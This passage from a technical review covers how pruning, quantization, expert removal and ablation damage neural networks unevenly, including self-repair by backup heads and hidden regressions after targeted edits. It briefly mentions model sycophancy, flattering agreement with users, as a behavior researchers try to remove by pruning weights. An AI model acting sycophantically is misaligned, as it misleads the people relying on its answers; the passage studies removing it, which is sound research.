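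They looked for damage in categories and in individual images. For each category, they tested whether accuracy had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. For each image, they compared the most common label among the 30 unpruned networks, $y_0$, with the most common label among the 30 networks that had lost a fraction $t$ of their weights, $y_t$. If $y_0 \neq y_t$, the image is a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE. Neither label has to be correct, so PIEs can be found without knowing the true labels.

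| | Accuracy (%) | Categories significantly affected | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but 170 categories moved away from the average, some doing better and some worse. The average loss was far larger than the average gain.

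Part of this is noise. At the 5% threshold the team used, about 50 of 1,000 unaffected categories would pass by chance, so the 68 that passed at 30% pruning are weak evidence of a real effect. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes a network, yet it produced more PIEs than 30% pruning did. Many of those images are probably near-ties, where the vote among 30 networks could go either way. At 90% pruning, 637 categories passed the threshold and a tenth of all test images were PIEs, which is far too many for noise to explain.

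Hooker and colleagues' table doesn't show that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning at equal accuracy. They concluded that quantization does less because 8-bit rounding affected 119 categories and 90% pruning affected 637, but 90% pruning also lowered accuracy far more. The fairer comparison is with 30% pruning, which left the same accuracy as 8-bit rounding and affected fewer categories.

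### Rare, difficult or mislabeled?

The PIEs were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all ImageNet test images. The team also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the other images. They found several objects in 59% of the PIEs and 40% of the other images. They also judged that 44% of the PIEs required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images.

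Hooker and colleagues describe this as damage to the "long tail" of infrequent examples. But the survey is better evidence for difficulty than for rarity, and a changed answer on a mislabeled photograph may not be a loss. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) point out that measures of this kind don't distinguish rare examples from noisy ones. They built image sets with known rare examples and known scrambled labels. After ordinary training, the networks' confidence was similarly low on both. When the team added flipped or cropped copies of the images, confidence rose much more on the rare examples than on the mislabeled ones.

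Pruning also reduced accuracy on corrupted images, where bad labels can't explain the damage. Compared with unpruned networks, networks with 90% of their weights removed lost about 5% of their accuracy on clean photographs, 8% on photographs with changed brightness, and 40% on photographs with one kind of added grain. A standard test set contains few grainy photographs, but a cheap camera produces many in poor light.

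### Rare groups and rare sentences

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) applied the method to networks trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set, and blond people not labeled male made up 14%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which networks misclassified people as blond rose by 49.5% among men and by 6.3% among everyone else.

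That contrast is smaller in absolute terms because the rate for men started very low. It rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to 4.4% for everyone else. The opposite error, missing hair that really is blond, rose from 62.7% to about 68% for men and from 19.1% to about 27% for everyone else, so the more common group had the larger increase on that measure. The study shows that the changes were uneven, but it provides weaker evidence that the rarest group always suffers most.

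Pruning can also leave groups unharmed. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, a 2023 study that extends this work, reports that image networks may show no added bias with up to 90% of their weights removed, and examines the bias that emerges beyond that level. Its procedure included further training after pruning, which can repair damage by adjusting the remaining weights.

*The Low-Resource Double Bind* (Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker, 2021), an early study of pruning in language tasks, found both harm and benefit. It pruned small transformers that translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. With 50% to 80% of the weights removed, all four kept at least 95% of their score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Losses were proportionally larger on randomly chosen sentences than on a test set built from the most frequent ones, as the long-tail account predicts.

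The German results complicate that account. Removing 90% of the weights lowered BLEU on training sentences with the rarest words from 62.0 to 24.9, so the unpruned network had evidently memorized much of its training text. On new, randomly chosen sentences with the rarest words, the score rose slightly, from 22.4 to 23.1. Pruning also helped the networks handle text very unlike the religious magazines they were trained on. When pruned networks get worse on rare cases, they may be losing memorized detail that was of little use elsewhere.

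### Which facts go first in large language models?

Large language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask for a particular fact and estimate how often it appears in training text. Wang and Bagci did this for capital cities and science questions, using the seven kinds of damage described in the previous section. Four of the methods damage a model at random, by adding noise, zeroing weights, silencing neurons or dropping layers. The other three are standard compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT prune weights, and GPTQ quantizes them.

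For each fact that the intact model knew, they counted how often the answer appeared in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and how often it survived across all the damaged versions of the model. Common answers survived more often, with median rank correlations of 0.42 for capitals (using how often the country and its capital appear together) and 0.38 for science questions. The correlation was only 0.08 in a control task where models looked up a code printed in the prompt, which requires no stored knowledge. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually chose one more common than the correct answer.

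Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, seem to have found the reverse. They compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion weights with 11 methods and tested them on PopQA, which sorts factual questions by the popularity of their subjects. The compressed models still answered questions about popular subjects most accurately, but their accuracy on those questions had fallen by a larger proportion. Under one mild method, which drops 5% of the layers, models lost 19.1% of the answers they had known about obscure subjects and 38–40% of those about more popular ones. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

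Wang and Bagci explain the conflict by distinguishing a rare subject from a rare answer. Among capitals, the frequency of the capital's name predicted whether a fact survived even after they controlled for the frequency of the country's name, but the country's frequency added almost nothing. A question about an obscure village may have a common answer, such as "France". They also object that Wu and colleagues didn't limit their comparison to facts the intact model knew. That applies to the accuracy ratios but not to the 19.1% figure, which counts only answers that were right before compression. The distinction between subject and answer is the more convincing argument. If damaged models fall back on common answers, they would still do well on obscure questions whose answers are common. Nobody seems to have sorted PopQA by answer frequency to check.

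Other evidence suggests that compression affects rare knowledge more than common knowledge. *ACE-Compression* (2026) compares C-Eval, a Chinese exam of broad academic subjects, with RoleEval, which asks about particular people and characters. Pruned models lost proportionally more on RoleEval than on C-Eval, while quantized models showed only a modest gap between the two.

The two sides disagree about which facts disappear, but neither found that mild compression is harmless. At settings where standard scores suggested little damage, Wu and colleagues' models got 22% to 35% of the PopQA questions they had answered correctly before compression wrong. The models remained fairly confident in these new wrong answers, usually giving them a calibrated probability of around 0.4 to 0.6.

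### Frequency, difficulty and the form of the answer

To compare whole tasks, Wang and Bagci described each one's decline with a simple formula. If $c$ is the share of above-chance accuracy that a task keeps at damage level $d$, then

$$c(d) \approx e^{-n\,h(d)}$$

Here $h(d)$ is the damage strength, which is the same for every task, and $n$ is the task's fragility. A task with twice the $n$ of another reaches any given level of loss at half the damage strength. Within one model, the 16 tasks ranked in nearly the same order of fragility under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their fragilities. The order under compression matched the order under random damage almost as well, with a correlation of 0.875.

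In six of seven models, the intact model's answer margins on a task (the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one) predicted the task's fragility better than the model's accuracy on it did. Capitals of well-known countries had large margins and failed last. General-knowledge questions from MMLU failed earlier than the average task, and sums became more fragile with every extra number to add. Margins therefore help explain which tasks fail first. They were a poor guide for single facts, though frequency helps explain which facts fail first within a task.

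The form of the answer also mattered. Under compression, writing an answer was about 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, putting it in a simple data format called JSON was 2.1 times as fragile, and writing it twice with a comma between was 6.5 times as fragile. Most failures on that last task were layout errors, and most of those responses still contained the correct answer. Damaged models made the same kind of error when calling an outside program. About 68% of the new errors were formatting errors, and in 77% of those the model had chosen the right function and inputs. A program that expects exact formatting would still reject those calls.

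Such differences explain some of the contradictions in earlier research. Guessing alone gets about 50% on a yes-or-no test, so scores can't fall as far as they can on a test of written answers, however much the model has lost. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of fragile tasks, correcting for guessing or comparing tasks within one format. The reported difference shrank, vanished or reversed in nine of them.

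The order also has limits. It held within each model under GPTQ, but the GPTQ orders of different models were almost unrelated, with a median correlation of 0.095. It also failed for long answers such as code and step-by-step reasoning. Only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. This is a serious gap because people mostly use current models for long answers.

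### Removing whole experts

Pruning the experts of a mixture-of-experts model is closer to targeted removal, because engineers delete whole components and often don't retrain the model afterward. They prune experts to save memory, because every expert has to stay loaded.

Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, removed a quarter of the experts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and from a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4. They compared several ways of choosing which experts to remove. REAP keeps experts that the router selects often and that produce large outputs, while a simpler rule uses only the router's choices. The table gives accuracy in percent.

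| | gpt-oss intact | REAP | Router only | Gemma 4 intact | REAP | Router only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.9 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 76.7 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 75.6 | 35.6 | 50.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.5 | 47.7 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 53.5 | 46.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 95.3 | 91.6 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 91.5 |
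| MMLU | 84.0 | 77.4 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.5 | 64.3 | 66.3 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 69.6 |

On Gemma 4, REAP reduced the GSM8K score by less than a point and the AIME score by 40 points. AIME has only 30 problems, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing only GSM8K would have missed it. On gpt-oss, REAP preserved competition mathematics much better than the router-only rule did, but it lost more than twice as many points in graduate-level science. Removing random experts from gpt-oss improved perplexity on Wikipedia text from 126 to 41 while the AIME score fell from 77% to 33%, so perplexity was misleading as a measure of the damage.

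Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trace the problem to averaging. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to spread tokens evenly, so each of a layer's 32 experts handles about 3.1% of them. One expert might receive 3.8% of the mathematical tokens and 2.4% of the tokens in computer code. These average to 3.1%, so a score based on the average doesn't show that mathematics depends on that expert more than code does. Their method instead measures each expert's share of tokens separately for each subject, and repeatedly raises the scores of experts used by whichever subject stands to lose the most. On Gemma 4, this kept AIME at 72.2% and GPQA at 67.9%.

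Their results only weakly support their claim that lopsided losses are specific to models with such evenly spread routing, and that other models decline in proportion across tasks. Gemma 4's routing is not evenly spread by their measure, yet it had the largest drop in competition mathematics under REAP. On the older Mixtral 8x7B, which they use as the contrasting case, the router-only rule cut the GSM8K score from 31.4% to 3.0%, while GPQA rose from 31.1% to 37.7%. REAP worked much better on Mixtral, keeping most scores within a few points, so a good selection rule can avoid most of the imbalance there. Their method, which had protected Gemma 4, reduced Mixtral's GSM8K score to 3.5%.

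### A harder test, a clearer decline

The choice of test also affects how much damage is visible. In *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) removed between one and four of the eight experts in every layer of Mixtral. They briefly trained the router on general instructions, noted which experts' routing changed least, and deleted those experts from the original model. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, fell from 44.8% with all eight experts to 40.2%, 35.8%, 31.4% and 27.5% as one, two, three and four experts per layer were removed.

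Earlier studies of expert pruning in Mixtral had mostly reported standard MMLU scores, often at only two levels of pruning, so they couldn't have shown this steady decline. Janati and colleagues also blame MMLU's four-option format, which makes a damaged model's guesses more likely to be correct. Guessing can explain only part of the difference between MMLU and the ten-option MMLU-Pro. A model that forgets an answer and guesses at random is still right 25% of the time with four options and 10% of the time with ten. If it forgot the same share of answers on both tests, its score would therefore fall 1.2 times as much on MMLU-Pro. In the Gemma 4 experiment, where the same pruned model took both tests, REAP lowered the score by 7.6 points on MMLU and 14.2 on MMLU-Pro, a ratio of almost 1.9. MMLU-Pro's harder questions probably explain much of the rest.

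Other skills declined at different rates. In one set of deletions, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 52% after the first expert in each layer was removed, then fell to 40%, 27% and 12% as more were removed. ARC-Challenge lost less than eight points over the same range. Janati and colleagues suggest that the experts needed for arithmetic got no special protection because general instructions rarely involve chains of arithmetic. They cite another team that removed half the experts and found GSM8K accuracy was at least nine points higher when they used mathematical text instead of generic text to choose which experts to keep.

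### How far does the analogy with targeted removal go?

Loss rates from compression can't be used to estimate how much damage a targeted removal will do, because the two methods choose components in almost opposite ways. Someone compressing a model may remove half of its weights, picking those that seem to matter least on a sample of text. Shapira and colleagues removed only about one weight in ten million, but they picked the ones that seemed to matter most for sycophancy. Removing so few weights isn't necessarily safe, because researchers choose them for the size of their effect.

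The order of losses may not carry over to targeted removals. Wang and Bagci found a common order when damage was spread through much of the network, but they note that when damage is confined to particular components of a language model, the deficits depend on which components are damaged. After a targeted removal, the behaviors most at risk should be those that share components with the targeted behavior, whether they are rare or common. Removing sycophancy might leave a model's recall of obscure capitals intact but change how it responds to a legitimate correction. Weakly held answers are still vulnerable to any disturbance, but a small, well-placed removal may disturb most of them very little.

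Compression methods use calibration text to estimate which parts of a model matter, and targeted removals usually use a retain set for the same purpose. Shapira and colleagues' filter would allow the removal of a weight that matters only for an ability missing from their retain set, just as the experts needed for arithmetic could look dispensable to Janati and colleagues' method. The expert-pruning results are the closest parallel because they involve whole components and show that changing the selection rule changes which skill suffers. Even so, removing a quarter of a model's experts is a far larger intervention than switching off a few attention heads.

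The same caution applies to reassuring results. The image networks that showed no added bias at 90% pruning could recover through further training, and Ahia and colleagues' translation networks also kept training as they lost weights. Someone who sets a few weights to zero in a finished language model usually doesn't train it further, so any recovery has to come from the remaining components with their weights unchanged.

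## How does the rest of the network respond to a removal?

After a removal, later components often make up for part of the loss, even though their weights haven't changed. Because of this self-repair, a behavior can survive the removal of the components that normally produce it, and a component can look unimportant simply because others compensate when it is gone.

### Eleven heads and one name

The best-studied example is GPT-2 Small working out whether Mary or John receives the apple. A model converts raw scores, called logits, into probabilities, and the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an average logit gap of 2.57 between the right and wrong names, which makes the right name about 13 times as likely.

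In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Gong and colleagues set all three to zero, the gap shrank by only 0.28, and the right name was still about ten times as likely as the wrong one. Wang's team had also found eight backup heads, which do little in the intact model but much more once the name movers are removed. The table compares how much the gap shrinks when these heads are removed all at once with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

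| Heads removed | Separate effects, added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For eleven random heads, the two figures are about equal, so the excess is specific to this group.

Since the residual stream is a sum, we can calculate how much each head's own output adds to the gap. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. Without the name movers, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so slightly over half of the recovery among attention heads comes from outside the known backups. The other heads include two "negative name movers", which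 normally lower the score of the correct name.

Removing all eleven heads doesn't eliminate the behavior either. A gap of about 1.27 remains, and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right.

### From the Hydra effect to ordinary text

Wang's team suspected that backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where they found self-repair in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

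In one experiment, researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared how much it added to the logit of the model's preferred answer (its direct effect) with how far that logit fell when the layer was ablated. The fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers may also depend on the missing output, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. When middle layers were ablated, changes later in the network restored about 70% of the lost logit.

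McGrath and colleagues named this after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, and they found two patterns behind it. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before. In others, late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer lowered it by less. They illustrated the difference with a toy network whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ equals some input $u$ until someone ablates it to zero:

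$$\text{erasure: } f = -x \qquad\qquad \text{self-repair: } f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In both versions, ablating $x$ leaves the output unchanged. In the erasure version, $f$ follows the same rule throughout and has less to cancel once $x$ is gone, while in the self-repair version, $f$ is inactive until $x$ is removed. Comparing only the output before and after the ablation can't distinguish these versions, and the two 2026 studies below disagree about which is more accurate.

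Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads rather than whole layers and used ordinary text, which is a broader test than factual questions. They used a million tokens for most of their models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

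When many of the heads in the later layers of several model families were removed, the rest of the network compensated to some degree. This repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. There was hardly any on some tokens, while on others it exceeded what the head had contributed, so the model predicted the next token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

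One cause they did identify resembles the toy erasure rule. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect on any one token, but which neurons they were varied between tokens. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. There may therefore be no single backup that someone could also remove to eliminate a behavior for good.

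### Finding a backup that does nothing yet

If a backup matters only after something else has gone, ablating it in the intact model will show little. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, tests each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once in a model that already lacks a chosen set of heads $S$ (here, the three name movers). Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits and $z_M$ the logits after removing a set $M$. The two effects of removing head $u$ are

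$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

and the head's score is the growth in the size of its effect:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it, averaged over prompts. Shifting all logits equally changes neither this variance nor the probabilities. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

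The team also proved that measurements of single components in the intact model can be insufficient. Their proof constructs a tiny network with output

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \bigl[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\bigr]\,w$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary components are present and 0 once they are gone, $a_b$ is the activity of a backup, and $w$ is the signal the network needs. A useless component $n$ has the same activity as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact network $q = 1$, so the backup's term is multiplied by zero. Removing the backup changes nothing and the output's derivative with respect to it is zero, both of which are also true of $n$. No score calculated from activity, derivatives and single ablations can therefore distinguish the two. When the primary components go, $q$ becomes 0 and the backup supplies the whole of $w$.

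The change in a head's effect, $\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u$, equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads, in pairs, triples and larger groups. Testing each head twice is enough to measure that total without trying every combination.

In GPT-2 Small, the method ranked 141 candidate heads, including the eight known backups. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing. The best standard attribution score on the intact model reached 0.665. The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers. Conditioning on these trios instead gave an AUC of only about 0.40.

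The comparison with 0.665 understates how informative intact models are. The proof covers facts about each component in isolation, but some useful facts involve two components. With nothing removed, ranking heads by how closely their output strength rises and falls with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. Even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were known backups.

Some of the other four may be real compensators that nobody had labeled. After removing the name movers, the team froze chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model so that they couldn't respond. Freezing the eight known backups removed a further 0.57 of the gap between the names, and freezing the method's own top eight removed 0.90. Freezing eight random heads removed 0.27, with a spread larger than 0.27.

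The evidence from outside this one circuit is weaker. Across four kinds of heads in GPT-2 Small, the average rank correlation between a head's score and its measured share of the repair was 0.12. In eight other models, removing a primary set of heads plus ten chosen by the method did more damage than removing the primary set plus ten random heads. However, choosing the ten by a standard attribution score worked about as well on average.

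The method also measures only one kind of compensation. Judging from the formula, a head that helps by opposing the right answer less should score low, because its effect is smaller after the removal. This matters because heads outside the known backups provided more than half of the recovery.

### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components respond to a signal in the same way at all times, and that an ablation only reveals how they respond when the signal is weaker. In their account, these components don't switch on after a failure, as the term "backup" suggests.

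To test this they needed to turn a signal down gradually. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activity is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, let $m$ be the average of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. The team then set the neuron to

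$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal activity. At 0 it sits halfway between the two statements and no longer distinguishes them, and at $-1$ it has the activity that belongs to the partner, so the signal is reversed.

At each dose, they measured what a later component $r$ contributes to the correct verdict by exchanging its activity for its activity on the partner statement and recording how much the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. They found that the contribution is approximately a straight line:

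$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the component's contribution depends on the core's signal, and $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when that signal is zero. A component with a positive slope is called a "relay", and one with a negative slope is called a "counterweight" because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

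A neuron near the end of the Mistral model shows how this resembles repair. On true statements, its fitted line is $-0.40 - 0.40\lambda$. In the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) it contributes $-0.80$, so it works against the correct answer. It contributes $-0.40$ when the core carries no signal ($\lambda = 0$) and about zero when the signal is reversed ($\lambda = -1$). The change from $-0.80$ to $-0.40$ raises the margin by 0.40, just as a new component contributing 0.40 would, but the neuron follows the same line in all three cases.

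Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. The team fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, then used them to predict results at doses of one half and minus one half. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. If the components had not responded until most of the signal was gone, the results at these intermediate doses would have been quite different.

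The count of 68 is for components with a nonzero slope, which doesn't establish that their responses follow a straight line. A slightly curved fit predicted the held-out doses with about a sixth of the squared error, so the linear law is a good approximation. It breaks down beyond a full reversal of the signal, where the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question, read from a single answer token, and chose components whose weights visibly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Another selection could give a very different ratio of counterweights to relays.

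They also tried the law on the Mary-and-John task, using two of the three name movers as the core. Of the ten known heads late enough in the network to be affected, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five they list as backups. One of the negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, $-0.89$. This fits the large recovery Gong and colleagues measured outside the known backups.

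Gong and colleagues' own data also favor a gradual response. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from losing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

The two studies report different results for head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues cite it as a dormant backup because its direct contribution to the gap rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, its slope can't be distinguished from zero. These results don't contradict each other, because one team deleted three heads while the other altered the signal in two, and they measured contributions differently. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law doesn't describe components that barely respond in the intact model and become active only under ablation, and that their results don't rule such components out.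 "Nothing switches on" is a reasonable summary of most of the components they tested, but it can't yet be extended to self-repair in general.

### One ablation, many doses

The dose scale also applies to ordinary ablation. Setting a core neuron to any fixed value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

which depends on the prompt through $m$ and $\Delta$. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of $-2$, which reverses the signal and overshoots. The false statement gets a dose of $+2$, which doubles its normal signal. If another pair has activities of 2.2 and 1.8, the same zero gives doses of $-10$ and $+10$. An experimenter who reports "we zero-ablated the neuron" has done something different to each of these four prompts.

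Mean ablation is better centered but still uneven. For the two name movers that Ahmad and colleagues used as a core, the median dose was close to 0, as intended. But the dose fell outside the range from $-1$ to $1$ on 8% of prompt pairs for one name mover and on 40% for the other. With resampling from other prompts in the same task, the dose depends largely on chance, because a replacement from the same class leaves the signal roughly unchanged and one from the opposite class reverses it.

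These differences may explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. They resampled from unrelated text, so they did not control the dose each token received. Nobody has yet measured how much of the variation between tokens would remain if the dose were held constant.

### How much is just rescaling?

Some self-repair needs no later head or neuron at all. Before converting the residual stream into logits, a transformer divides it by a number proportional to its overall size, a step called normalization. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. With divisors $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

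$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change of scale has hidden more than half of the loss without replacing any of the head's information.

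Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization contributes around 30%, but they describe this once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the self-repair, which are different quantities. They advise treating the number as rough. By contrast, Ahmad and colleagues report that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited.

The two figures don't really conflict, because the studies made different changes. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with unrelated material, which usually shrinks the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a meaningful signal with its opposite, which needn't shrink it. They checked one neuron in each of three models and say the result doesn't carry over to deletion. Their stronger argument is that several of their counterweights changed sign at high doses, which dividing by a positive number can't cause.

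Gong and colleagues deleted heads, then repeated their test with the divisors held at their values from the intact model. The known backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of the backups' apparent gain in importance in that circuit. This is a different quantity from the other two and can't determine either of them.

For pruning, the form of ablation matters more than the exact share. Pruning permanently sets a head's output to zero, and zero ablation tends to disturb the normalization divisor most. In the last layer of a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Only normalization could have caused this, because no other component came after the head.

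### What this means for hidden regressions

None of these four studies edited a model and then looked for lost abilities, so the conclusions here about hidden regressions are inferred from their results.

A removed behavior may survive on some inputs. If repair varies as much between prompts as it does between tokens of ordinary text, a 40% fall in the average could mean the behavior has vanished on some prompts and is untouched on others. A target set with few well-repaired prompts would make the removal look more complete than it is.

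Selection methods may also understate how much a component matters to abilities worth keeping. In their sycophancy study, Shapira and colleagues protected ordinary abilities with a filter that multiplies each weight by a derivative in the intact model, and the proof about dormant backups covers this kind of measurement. A weight that supports sycophancy could also belong to a backup for some rare ability. While the main components for that ability are working, the derivative on its prompts could be close to zero, and the filter would then allow the weight to be removed even if the retain set contained those prompts. Adding up the estimates for 1,000 weights can also understate their joint effect, as in the table of eleven heads, where the joint damage was nearly double the sum of the individual effects. Shapira and colleagues did test the pruned model itself, which reveals such damage in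 the behaviors they tested but not in others.

Losing a backup may do no visible harm at first. In GPT-2 Small, removing the eight backups reduces the gap between the names by 0.30, about an eighth. But if the three name movers are then removed, the gap shrinks by another 1.00, compared with 0.28 in a model that still has its backups. The first edit removes components that would have offset much of the damage from the second. A developer who prunes a model to reduce toxicity, then quantizes it, then prunes it again to reduce sycophancy might see steady scores after the first edit and blame the last one for a loss that the first made possible. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

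A component can be a backup on one kind of text and the main contributor on another. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads from the Mary-and-John task also move names in more general text without any ablation. If the inputs that depend on such a head are rare, a test set could easily contain only inputs on which it is redundant. Removing the head would then cause an immediate regression on the rare inputs, which the test wouldn't detect.

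Setting a component to zero changes its activity more on some prompts than on others, which could cause losses that are canceled by gains in an average. In the example with activities of 3 and 1, setting the neuron to zero pushes the model toward "false" on every statement. The model would get more true statements wrong and perhaps more false statements right, so its accuracy on a balanced test might hardly change. Permanently setting a weight to zero has this effect on every prompt where the component matters, and the developer can't choose a smaller change for the prompts on which zero is extreme.

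## Why are rarely used abilities exposed when components are removed?

Many components seem to do several unrelated things, so deleting one to remove an unwanted behavior can also damage other abilities. The scores that researchers use to choose components give little weight to anything a component does rarely, so a rare ability can depend on the same component as the unwanted behavior without noticeably affecting the score.

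### Several features in one neuron

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. A single neuron often responds to several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern of activity across several neurons and the patterns overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example, with three colors as features and only two neurons:

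$$\text{red} = (1,\,0) \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To check for a color, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by its value in that color's pattern and adds the results. If only green is present, the check for green gives 1 and the checks for red and blue give −½, which the network can treat as zero. If green and blue are both present, the checks for green and blue each give only ½. Sharing neurons therefore interferes with detection only when features occur together. If each color appears independently in 1% of inputs, green and blue occur together in one input in 10,000.

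Suppose that green is an unwanted behavior. A researcher sees that the second neuron is active for green and inactive for red, and deletes it. Red is unaffected, but green and blue both become (−½, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them. If the retain set is almost entirely red inputs, testing on it will reveal little of the damage to blue.

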